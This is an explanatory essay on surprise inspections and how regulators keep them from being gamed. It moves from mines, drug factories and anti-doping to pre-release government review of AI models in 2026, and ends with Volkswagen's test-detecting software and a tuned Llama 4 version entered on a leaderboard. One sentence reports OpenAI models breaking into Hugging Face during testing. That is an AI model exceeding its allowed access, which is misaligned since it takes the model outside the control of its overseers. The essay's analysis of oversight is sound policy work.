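Once an unannounced inspection begins, staff know about it and can change what they do. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examined Medicare patients at 1,984 US hospitals. Among patients admitted during the week of an unannounced inspection, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the three weeks before or after. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, and the confidence interval only just excluded zero.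 Infections and other measures of safety did not change significantly, so it isn't clear what staff did differently. Still, an inspector who has several days should first check what staff can change fastest, such as records and daily routines, and leave slower-changing things, such as plumbing, until later.

### A secret date and a warning by radio

Before 1977, people often phoned US mines to say that inspectors were on their way, according to Doran and Lopez's *What qualifies as 'advance notice' under the Mine Act?* (2022). Congress responded with strict rules to keep inspections a surprise. Under the U.S. Code's *Inspections, investigations, and recordkeeping*, federal inspectors may enter any mine and must inspect every underground mine in full at least four times a year. A mine that releases more than a million cubic feet of methane a day also gets a spot inspection at least once every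 five working days, at irregular intervals. Giving advance notice of an inspection is a crime, punishable under the U.S. Code's *30 USC 820* by up to six months in prison, a fine of up to $1,000, or both.

On 5 April 2010, an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which inspects US mines, found that the operator, a subsidiary of Massey Energy, had routinely defeated its surprise inspections. Security Magazine reported that, according to prosecutors, security guards watched for inspectors and announced by radio as soon as one arrived. Dispatchers testified that they had orders to alert the miners underground and would face consequences if they didn't. The warnings gave miners time to fix or hide hazards, and the company changed the ventilation in the areas the inspectors planned to visit.

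The company used the time an inspector takes to get from the gate to the coal face, so it didn't need to know the date in advance.

Better secrecy would not have solved everything. Coal dust had built up throughout the mine over weeks and months. Nobody could have cleared it in the time it takes to ride underground, so the inspectors should have found it despite the warnings. An internal MSHA review later criticised their work. The company also recorded some hazards in a private set of books and left them out of the official ones. Although MSHA ran an anonymous hotline, it had received no complaints about conditions underground in about four years. Miners testified that managers had threatened the jobs of people who raised safety concerns.

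The mine's head of security, Hughie Stover, went to prison for three years, according to Claims Journal's *Ex-Mine Security Chief Gets 3 Year Prison Term* (2012). The court convicted him of lying to investigators and obstructing the inquiry, not of giving the warnings. He had ordered a guard to throw away the logs in which his guards recorded the warnings, but the FBI recovered them from a dumpster, according to the West Virginia Record's *Conviction of former Montcoal security chief affirmed by Fourth Circuit*. Without the logs, the case would have been much harder to prove.

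Other mines kept passing warnings of inspections after the disaster. MSHA caught another mine doing so in West Virginia in March 2012, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *MSHA* (2012). A month later, inspectors at a Kentucky mine listened in on the phone line to the miners. Someone underground asked the dispatcher if there was "company outside", and he said there was. The operator contested the citation until a federal appeals court upheld it in 2022, the Department of Labor reported. Listening to the phone takes little effort, and inspectors should do it routinely at any site where they need time to reach the work.

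### Drug factories at home and abroad

The FDA rarely tells American drug factories that an inspection is coming, but it used to give foreign ones up to 12 weeks' notice, according to CIDRAP's *New report highlights weak FDA oversight*. No law required this, according to a note on the change by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The reasons were mostly practical, since inspectors going abroad may need visas and interpreters and don't want to fly to India and find a plant closed. But the FDA was giving the most notice abroad, where it did most of its drug inspections. In the 2023 fiscal year it carried out 621 foreign inspections and 444 domestic ones, according to the GAO.

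The FDA started a pilot of unannounced inspections in India in March 2022 and in China in July 2023. By May 2024 it had made 94 of 114 pilot inspections in India without notice, and 16 of 28 in China, according to NSF's *US FDA* (2025). In January 2025 the agency was still evaluating the pilot's interim results, Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA's inspections of foreign drug manufacturers remain challenged* reported. That May it announced that it would extend surprise inspections to other countries.

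The expansion is probably right, given how much a factory can do in 12 weeks. But the FDA can't show this by counting how many plants fail each kind of inspection. According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Surprise, Surprise*, the FDA has often kept surprise visits abroad for companies it already suspected. Those companies would fail more often even with notice. The GAO had advised the FDA to follow good practice in designing the pilot. The simplest way to do that would be to take all the plants due for a routine inspection and decide by lot which get notice.

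The FDA can't get a court order to enter a factory in India, but under a 2012 law it can treat a drug as adulterated and stop it at the border if the factory delays, limits or refuses an inspection. This works well because a company that wants American customers gains little by keeping the inspector waiting.

### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone that was not approved for medical use. Around 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants before French regulators discovered the fraud in 2010. In the European Union, manufacturers choose and pay the private bodies that check high-risk medical devices, and PIP had hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland. According to a 2017 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit, and never examined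 the company's business records or had the implants inspected. PIP's founder told police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from the auditors.

Advance notice made it easy for workers to move the unapproved silicone out of sight before each visit. But the auditors could have caught PIP even on an announced visit by comparing how much approved gel it bought with how many implants it sold, unless it had falsified those figures too.

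The EU's medical device regulation, which has applied since 2021, requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years. The auditors must keep their plan secret from the manufacturer and test samples of the product. Testing matters as much as surprise, because a manufacturer can swap a barrel in a storeroom more easily than the silicone in a finished implant. But one unannounced audit in five years is not much, and the manufacturer still pays the auditor.

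### When a few hours' notice is short enough

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. In countries that have accepted its Additional Protocol, inspectors can usually get into any building on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. Two hours' notice would be far too long in a coal mine or a restaurant, but a country can't dismantle a hall full of centrifuges in that time, and uranium leaves traces that are very hard to remove.

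In 2003 Iran refused for months to let IAEA inspectors take samples at a workshop called Kalaye Electric, and renovated the building in the meantime. The inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium. Notice therefore does little harm if it is shorter than the time a violator needs to get rid of the evidence. Nuclear inspections depend on a country's consent, which is their weak point. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, in 2021.

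Small doses of some banned drugs become undetectable within hours, so drug testers need to arrive without notice, and to do that they need to know where athletes are. The World Anti-Doping Agency's rules require leading athletes to report where they will be every day, including a 60-minute slot when they must be available for a test. Testers can also come at other times. An athlete who misses three tests, or files wrong information three times, within 12 months faces a ban of up to two years.

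Once the tester has found the athlete, someone has to keep the athlete in sight until the sample is complete. The US Anti-Doping Agency's 2012 report on the cyclist Lance Armstrong cites a teammate's testimony that when a tester arrived at the team's lodgings in 1998, the team doctor smuggled a bag of saline past the tester under a raincoat. Infusing saline dilutes the blood, which hides one of the signs of doping.

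This system puts a heavy burden on athletes, most of whom don't cheat, because they have to tell a sports authority where they sleep. The European Court of Human Rights accepted in 2018 that France's version served a legitimate purpose. Factories and mines don't move, so a regulator can inspect them without notice and without asking for such intrusive information.

### What a surprise inspection needs

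| Condition | How a company gets around it | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Legal entry | It sends the inspector away and prepares while the regulator goes to court | A warrant obtained before the visit, or a law that allows entry without one |
| Unpredictable date | It works out the schedule, or relaxes after the year's last visit | A new random draw each month |
| Secrecy inside the regulator | It hears of the visit from a local official, a hotel or a visa office | Few people know the date, and staff book travel late |
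| Immediate access | Guards warn everyone while the inspector signs in | Inspectors go straight to the work and monitor phones and radios |
| Penalty for delay | It stalls, because stalling costs less than being caught | The regulator treats a refusal as a failed inspection |

A surprise inspection can fail if any one of these conditions is missing. At Upper Big Branch, the inspectors had a right of entry and could keep their inspection dates secret, but they couldn't reach the coal face immediately.

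The penalty for delaying an inspection should be at least as large as the penalty for the worst violation the delay could hide. If the fine for a violation is $10 million and the fine for keeping an inspector at the gate is $100,000, a guilty company will make her wait. Anti-doping rules meet this standard, since an athlete who refuses a test can be banned for four years, the usual ban for deliberate doping. In mining, a $1,000 fine for warning of an inspection is trivial compared with the production a mine loses if an inspector closes a section. Prison is a more serious threat, but only if prosecutors can prove who gave the warning.

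Secrecy inside the regulator is the hardest condition for outsiders to check. A regulator can look for leaks by recording who knew about each visit and when they found out, then checking whether sites do better on visits that more people knew about. This may show where to investigate, though it won't prove that anyone leaked.

### Entering without a warrant in the United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In 1975 an OSHA inspector asked to see the working area of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho, which OSHA had selected for inspection without having received a complaint. The owner, Bill Barlow, refused to let him in without a warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down the part of the law that allowed OSHA to inspect without a warrant.

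But the Court made these warrants fairly easy to get. OSHA doesn't need evidence that a particular business has broken the law. It can instead show that it chose the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria, so a random draw can help justify a warrant. A judge can also issue the warrant without telling the company, which keeps the inspection a surprise if the agency gets the warrant before it visits. If the agency goes to court only after the company refuses entry, the company has time to prepare. Getting a warrant for every visit would waste effort, because most businesses let inspectors in, but it makes sense for a company that has refused before.

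Closely regulated industries are an exception. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police had inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found parts of stolen cars. The Supreme Court upheld the search and set three conditions for inspections of this kind:

- the government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business;
- inspections without a warrant must be necessary for the regulation to work;
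- the law must do the job of a warrant by telling owners that they will face inspections, and by limiting their time, place and scope.

The Court had already accepted warrantless mine inspections in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), partly because mine operators could hide hazards while an inspector went to get a warrant. It has since kept the exception narrow. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court refused to apply the exception to hotels and said it had recognised only four such industries: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. Lower courts have added others, including drug manufacturing. A legislature that wants surprise inspections in a new industry should therefore write detailed limits into the law, in case the exception applies, and provide a fast way to get a warrant, in case it doesn't.

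EU device auditors avoid the problem because manufacturers have to agree to surprise visits in their contracts.

### When notice is better

Notice is sensible when a visit would be pointless without the right people or a running process. An unannounced inspector may find that the one engineer who understands the control system is on holiday or that the production line is idle. When the FDA checks whether a factory can make a new drug as proposed, it may learn most by watching a trial batch, which the factory makes only occasionally. Notice is also sensible if an unprepared visitor would be in danger, or if the inspector is gathering information rather than looking for violations. Even the US mine law lets health researchers announce visits to study accidents and diseases, though not visits to check compliance.

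Wasted trips alone are rarely a good reason to give notice. If inspectors find 80% of violations on a surprise visit and 20% on an announced one, surprise visits find more until three-quarters of the trips are wasted. If notice cuts detection only to 61%, as the Las Vegas figures suggest for a short warning, surprise visits find fewer once about a quarter of the trips are wasted. A regulator should therefore estimate how much its companies can hide when given notice before it decides that surprise visits are too expensive.

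Very short notice is sometimes a good compromise. Australia requires it for hospital accreditation, and 48 hours is a typical period, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety*. A hospital can make sure the right doctors are present in that time but can't easily retrain its nurses. It could still rewrite a log, so the regulator should ask for copies of important records when it gives notice.

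Remote inspections are harder to carry out without notice. In May 2020, Maricopa County in Arizona moved routine inspections of kitchens in places like hospitals and nursing homes to video calls. Makofske's *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* compares these calls with in-person visits. Someone at the kitchen has to answer the call and hold the camera, so the inspector sees only what that person shows her. A video call may be enough to confirm that a kitchen has replaced a broken refrigerator, but it is a poor way to look for problems that nobody has reported.

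Since 2002, Minneapolis has given each of about 1,000 higher-risk restaurants an announced inspection and then an unannounced one every year, according to *Beneficial Effects of Implementing an Announced Restaurant Inspection Program* (2020). At the announced visit, inspectors can go through the rules with the manager, who has set aside time for it. At the later visit, they can see whether the kitchen follows those rules on an ordinary day. If the city chose the order of the visits at random for each restaurant, it could also compare the results to find out how much its inspectors miss when they give notice.

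## How AI models are reviewed before release in 2026

In December 2026, a company can release a new AI model in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom without government approval. Governments test some models before release, and officials in Washington and Brussels have other legal ways to stop a model. A review is more than a formality only if a bad test result would change what happens to the model.

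| Arrangement | Who tests | Legal basis | Time allowed | Standard | Who can stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department agreements | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Voluntary | Agreed with the developer | No published pass mark | The developer |
| US order of June and framework of August | The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies | Voluntary | Up to 30 days | Classified | The developer |
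| White House accord of September | The company and an auditor it hires | Voluntary | None set | Each company's own | The company |
| US export controls | Nobody has to test | Statute | None set | No safety standard | The Commerce Department |
| EU AI Act | The developer, and the European Commission if it chooses | Statute | No waiting period | Duties in the Act | The Commission, in practice after release |
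| UK AI Security Institute | The institute | Voluntary | Agreed with the developer | No pass mark | The developer |

### The Commerce Department's testers

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and in 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. These agreements let government staff check models for national security risks, in classified settings if necessary, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

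If CAISI finds that a model could help someone build a weapon, it can tell the developer, but the developer decides what to do. The warning may still have an effect, because the developer may not have known about the problem, and a company that ignored a written government warning would be in a very weak position in court after a disaster.

The value of such testing depends on how often developers act on the results. Suppose CAISI's tests catch 75% of dangerous models, but developers hold back only a third of the models CAISI warns them about. The tests then stop 25% of dangerous models, the same share as much cruder tests that catch only 25% but always lead to a refusal. An agency that can't block a release therefore has to track what developers do after each warning.

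CAISI is also in a weak position within the government. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that CAISI had to take down its announcement of the May agreements soon after posting it, while the White House was working on an executive order. The order, signed in June, gave CAISI no role.

América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story in Spanish, reports that CAISI hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has had no permanent head since. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Assuming each specialist costs $250,000, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

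The same story reported that the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there could change or bury findings that the industry dislikes, while others think closer ties to the president might bring the centre more money and attention. Both could happen. Publishing the findings would be the best protection against their being buried, but by August the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems work, and members of Congress were asking why.

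The centre is still working on test methods. In September President Trump told agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" where the law allows, and the centre is now called CAISSI. On 24 November it asked for public comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance on measuring uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI model's help than without it. Anyone who wants to refuse a model because it helps people make weapons will need an agreed way to measure uplift.

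### The executive order of June

On 2 June, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order that requires several agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. A developer can ask the government whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA decides. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days.

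The order counts the 30 days back from the day the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", though news reports have often described the period as 30 days before public release. The government helps choose these partners, who get the model early so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks. The public may get the model later.

A finding that a model is very good at hacking can therefore change who gets it first, but not whether it goes on sale. Early access helps because a bank that has the model before criminals do can use it to find and fix holes in its own software. A head start would help much less with a model that helps people make biological weapons, since nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine in a few weeks. The order's classified tests cover only cyber capabilities.

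The 30-day limit on the review was a compromise. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), a draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14. Because the order's wording sets only a maximum, a developer that offered three days would still be taking part.

The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", although Tech Policy Press reported that some officials had compared the plan to an "FDA for AI". The order therefore lacks both the duty to test and the power to refuse, which Carpenter and Ezell define as the two parts of approval regulation. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) still considers it significant because it sets up classified tests and a government-run review before release. If Congress later made the review compulsory, the testers and their methods would already exist.

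### The unpublished framework of August

Officials completed the details of the framework in August. The Next Web reported that its tests and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic saw a draft. Companies that the White House did not invite to its meetings had to guess at the contents, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

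Some details of the review have leaked. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reported that it involves various officials instead of a single office. This brings in more kinds of expertise, but if no office is responsible for the conclusion, nobody has to sign it the way an FDA official signed the eteplirsen decision.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model produces more relevant results, but by then the developer may have booked computing capacity and promised the product to customers, so it will be reluctant to delay. An early check of the riskiest capabilities, followed by a shorter one just before release, would reduce this problem.

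During the review, the models are to stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and employees will have limited access. Fortune (2026) read this limit as possibly applying to the developer's own staff. If so, it would make theft less likely but could stop the developer from fixing problems the testers find.

Fortune reported that some smaller developers of open models, which the framework leaves out, fear that customers will switch to "government-approved" closed models. The government can't refuse a model under the framework, so completing the review doesn't show that a model did well. Customers who treated the review as government approval would turn it into a rubber stamp.

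Stan (September 2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the framework published. The big developers benefit from having seen rules that their rivals haven't, but that isn't enough to show capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. Someone would also have to show that the companies had worked to keep the rules secret.

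### The suspension of two Anthropic models

US export controls led to the suspension of two Anthropic models on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order. The models returned on 1 July. The order rules out licensing, but only for its own section on AI models. Another clause preserves any power an agency already has by law.

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends a technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals in the United States. It can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a general rule, and the Act exempts such decisions from most of the usual court review of agency action. An AI developer with users and staff from many countries may find it hard to comply without withdrawing a model from everyone.

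Here, unlike in the voluntary reviews, the government could make a model unavailable. But export law is meant to protect national security and foreign policy, and it sets no safety standard for AI models. An outsider who knows only the two dates can't tell whether the models became available again because of new evidence, a repair or a negotiation. A regulator can be strict and still make decisions that have little to do with the evidence, as did the regulator in the first section that refused applications by lot.

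Even if the department had to keep its reasons secret at first, it could later publish what kind of risk it found and what the developer had to do to get the suspension lifted.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed an accord with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of control at length:

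- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

The accord does not set up a common auditor or specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. An adverse finding goes to the company's own board, not to the government or the public. The board must make sure the problem is fixed, but nothing in the four layers requires it to hold back a model until then. A conscientious board might do so anyway, and directors who have read an auditor's warning can't later claim they didn't know.

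On 3 December the companies agreed on dates with the administration, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. It will also aim for its board committee to meet by 31 January. The auditor may therefore start work a month before there are standards to audit against, and the company being audited will write those standards. The dates are still useful because anyone can check in February whether the companies met them.

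The signatories also acknowledged that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. If Congress did, the most valuable addition would be a requirement to send the auditor's findings to a public body and the board at the same time.

### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives officials much more power. The makers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

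Enforcement usually starts with test results and other records, which the Commission can demand from the developer. If these aren't enough to establish whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through its programming interface or by deeper technical means, including access to the source code. It can then ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model.

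The Act calls these measures requests, but a developer that ignores one or refuses access for an evaluation can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

Even the maximum fine may not always deter the company. If it expected to earn €1 billion by keeping a risky model on sale for another year, it would still gain €400 million after paying the fine. But the Commission could act again, and the company would damage its reputation. A fine based on a share of turnover is also much harder to dismiss as a cost of doing business than the fines OSHA can impose on American employers.

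An adverse finding can therefore change the outcome in the EU, and the company can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts. The weakness is that a developer doesn't have to wait for a reply before releasing a model, and a later recall is of little use if the model is open. The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the AI Act's compute threshold or clearly will. The code of practice also asks signatories to give the AI Office a safety report by the time they release a model.

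Under the Act, developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply. This gives them more time to reconstruct old training records, and the extension matters less each month as newer models replace the old ones.

### Access without power in Britain

The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, has tested models from the leading developers before release. No law requires developers to give it access or wait for its results. The British government promised in 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models, but the institute's testing is still voluntary for developers.

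In 2026 the US government asked developers to withhold models from the institute, and later reversed the request. The institute has about eight times CAISI's budget, so a lack of resources does not explain the request. It depends on mostly American companies, which have to consider what their own government wants. When the White House completed its framework in August, it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner, according to Axios.

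British ministers could make the institute's access to a model a legal condition of selling it in the UK. That would protect the institute if a company changed its mind, but a developer under pressure from the US government might then delay its British release. Developers would also lose less by being excluded from the UK than from the EU, which is a much larger market. An agreement between the two governments would probably protect the institute's access better than a British law alone.

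### The bills in Congress

Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law by 2 December, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Several proposals would let the government stop a model, and they differ mainly in what happens if nobody acts.

Under the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, a model could go on sale unless the government intervened. The bill covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). They would have to report incidents, assess safety continually and undergo independent audits. The commerce secretary could issue an emergency order if a developer's activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).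 The order could suspend a model's development and internal use as well as its release. Had the bill been law, the secretary could have acted against the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face during testing, if he or she had judged the risk imminent and catastrophic.

"Imminent" and "catastrophic" set a very high bar. If an auditor found that a model made a serious cyberattack somewhat more likely, the secretary would probably have to allow the release. The power is therefore suitable for emergencies, but it can't replace an ordinary decision about whether a model is safe enough.

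The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, comes closer to drug regulation. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would look for capabilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days for the review, extendable by another 30, and the developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations.

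But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The drug law of 1938 had the same default, and Congress removed it in 1962. Suppose ten models arrived within two months and the NSA had enough staff to review six. The other four could be released without review, however dangerous they were. The sponsors presumably wanted to stop a slow agency from blocking the industry. That concern is reasonable, but giving developers the right to ask a court for a decision would address it without letting unreviewed models be released.

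In September, Senate negotiators from both parties were working on a draft AI bill. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and courts usually decide whether it did so after someone has been hurt. The power to block models would apply earlier. The negotiators disagreed about how far the bill should go, according to Gold (2026) in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*.

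Anthropic has proposed its own bill, which relies on a court order and sets thresholds of $1 billion in damage or 50 people harmed, the same figures California's law uses to define catastrophic risk. Having to persuade a judge makes it harder for officials to punish a company for political reasons. It also forces them to put their evidence on record, even if the judge has to read some of it in private. Going to court is slower, although US judges can issue temporary orders within days, or sooner in an emergency.

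Judges can't decide such a case from the size of the possible harm alone. A model with a 1 in 10 chance of causing $1 billion in damage has an expected cost of $100 million, while one with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the same damage has an expected cost of $100,000. A law that uses these thresholds also has to specify how likely the harm must be, or judges will each choose their own figure.

The elections on 3 November improved the prospects for a law making reviews compulsory, but also delayed it. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new Congress meets in January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that haven't passed by then. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which means at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes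 two-thirds of both chambers, or 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives. A veto is quite possible, because Trump's June order committed his administration to refusing "overly burdensome regulation".

Lori Trahan, the Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, published an outline of a new version on 19 November. The new version would let stronger state laws stand, whereas the original would have barred states from adding their own duties on audits and incident reports. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that it would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. Losing his support would make it harder to find the Republican votes the bill needs.

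### Too weak or too arbitrary

Gottheimer, a critic of these arrangements, argues that voluntary tests can't replace a compulsory review, because someone has to examine powerful models before their public release. He also thinks private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to do this for the government. Jake Taylor, who set up CAISI, criticizes the lack of a public standard. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), he argues that powerful systems need consistent checks against safety benchmarks that the public can see and interpret.

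Gottheimer's complaint applies to CAISI, the June order and the accord, where a developer can ignore a bad result. Taylor's applies to the secret framework and even more strongly to the export controls, because there the government can act on a judgement that nobody outside can examine. Giving the August framework a power to refuse while keeping its standard secret would address Gottheimer's complaint but make the problem Taylor raised worse. A developer would have to satisfy a test it might not be allowed to see, and a newcomer would know less than OpenAI about what the officials wanted. Publishing the standard without a power to refuse would be less risky, since customers, insurers and courts could use it even if the government did nothing.

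The best argument for voluntary testing is that the government needs to learn how to test models before it can sensibly refuse any. Suppose 10 of 200 models are dangerous, and today's tests catch half the dangerous ones but wrongly flag 20% of the safe ones. If the government refused every flagged model, it would stop 5 dangerous models and 38 safe ones. With better tests that caught 80% and wrongly flagged 5%, it would stop 8 dangerous models and about 10 safe ones. Developers may also be more open with testers who can't punish them.

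Even the poor tests would be worth using if releasing a dangerous model did more than about eight times the harm of refusing a safe one. It surely would for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, but it may not for one that writes slightly better phishing emails. The case for waiting is therefore much weaker for the most serious risks than for the rest.

Waiting also helps only if the government learns. A centre with no permanent head will lose much of what its staff find out, and when it stops publishing reports, nobody else can learn from its mistakes. Secret tests can train the NSA's staff but not the outside experts who might correct that staff's mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept AI systems on faith in institutions, without verifiable evidence. That applies to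 government testers as well as developers.

A voluntary phase would be easier to defend if it had an end date and the testers had to publish their error rates. They could measure these by planting known dangerous capabilities in some test models but not others, much as GAO used fake companies to test the nuclear regulator. Until the tests were good enough to justify refusing releases routinely, the government could keep a narrow emergency power to block a release, with written reasons and a quick hearing before a judge.

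## Checking that the tested model is the released model

From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected emissions tests. The cars ran their full emissions controls during the test and weakened them in normal driving, when they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The company and its Audi and Porsche brands sold about 590,000 of them. Every car had government approval, based on tests that correctly measured the cars' emissions in a laboratory.

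### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them over five routes in California. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. In a laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, which enforces the state's vehicle rules, the same two cars emitted about half the limit or less. The study didn't name the makes, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified both as Volkswagens.

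A gap between laboratory and road emissions doesn't prove cheating. The third car met the limit on most routes but emitted about ten times as much on hills. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) says European Commission researchers had reported in 2011 that cars polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. But the American results prompted US regulators to look for a cause, and they found the software, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

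Regulators publish the exact conditions of an emissions test so that any laboratory can repeat it fairly. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues point out that publishing them also lets a manufacturer program a car to recognise the test. They examined 926 versions of the software in a widely used engine controller and found potential cheating code in 406 of them.

Since 2017, new car models in the EU have had to pass a road test as well as a laboratory test, and the requirement has covered all new cars since September 2019, according to JTTRI, a Japanese transport research institute. Member states must now also test cars already in use, and outsiders may run their own tests. At least a fifth of the states' market checks must cover emissions, and the Commission can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car, according to the Council of the EU's *Approval and market surveillance for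 cars*. But countries with few new cars need to make only five checks, so a single emissions test would meet the one-fifth requirement.

The European Court of Auditors credited the road test with significantly reducing nitrogen oxides from diesel cars. It also warned that manufacturers might design cars to pollute less within the road test's official limits than outside them. Inspectors can reduce this risk by sometimes testing outside those limits.

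A test can mislead a regulator in three ways. The maker may submit a special version, it may change the product after the test, or the product may behave differently during the test. Volkswagen's cars behaved differently during tests. The company also admitted that in 2014 it used a software update to make cars already on the road better at recognising the test, while telling US regulators that the update would improve emissions. Inspectors can catch a special version by buying a car from a dealer, but a car that recognises the test will still pass if they test it in the usual laboratory.

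### A special version for a public ranking

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open model, and advertised its second place on LMArena, a public ranking. Visitors to LMArena compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta had entered an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation. When LMArena ranked the version that anyone could download, it came 32nd.

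Meta's announcement had mentioned the experimental chat version, but LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to voters, and LMArena tightened its own rules. LMArena ranks models rather than approving them, but a regulator that tested only the chat version would have approved a model that the public could not download.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta tested 27 private versions on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. As with drug trials, the best of many attempts can look good by chance. If 27 versions are equally good and random error in their scores has a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average. A regulator should therefore require the results for every version the developer tested.

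A cryptographic hash can show whether a developer has swapped the model. It is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from the model's file. Identical files always give the same hash, and changing even one weight gives a different one. The developer can give the regulator the hash when testing begins without revealing the weights.

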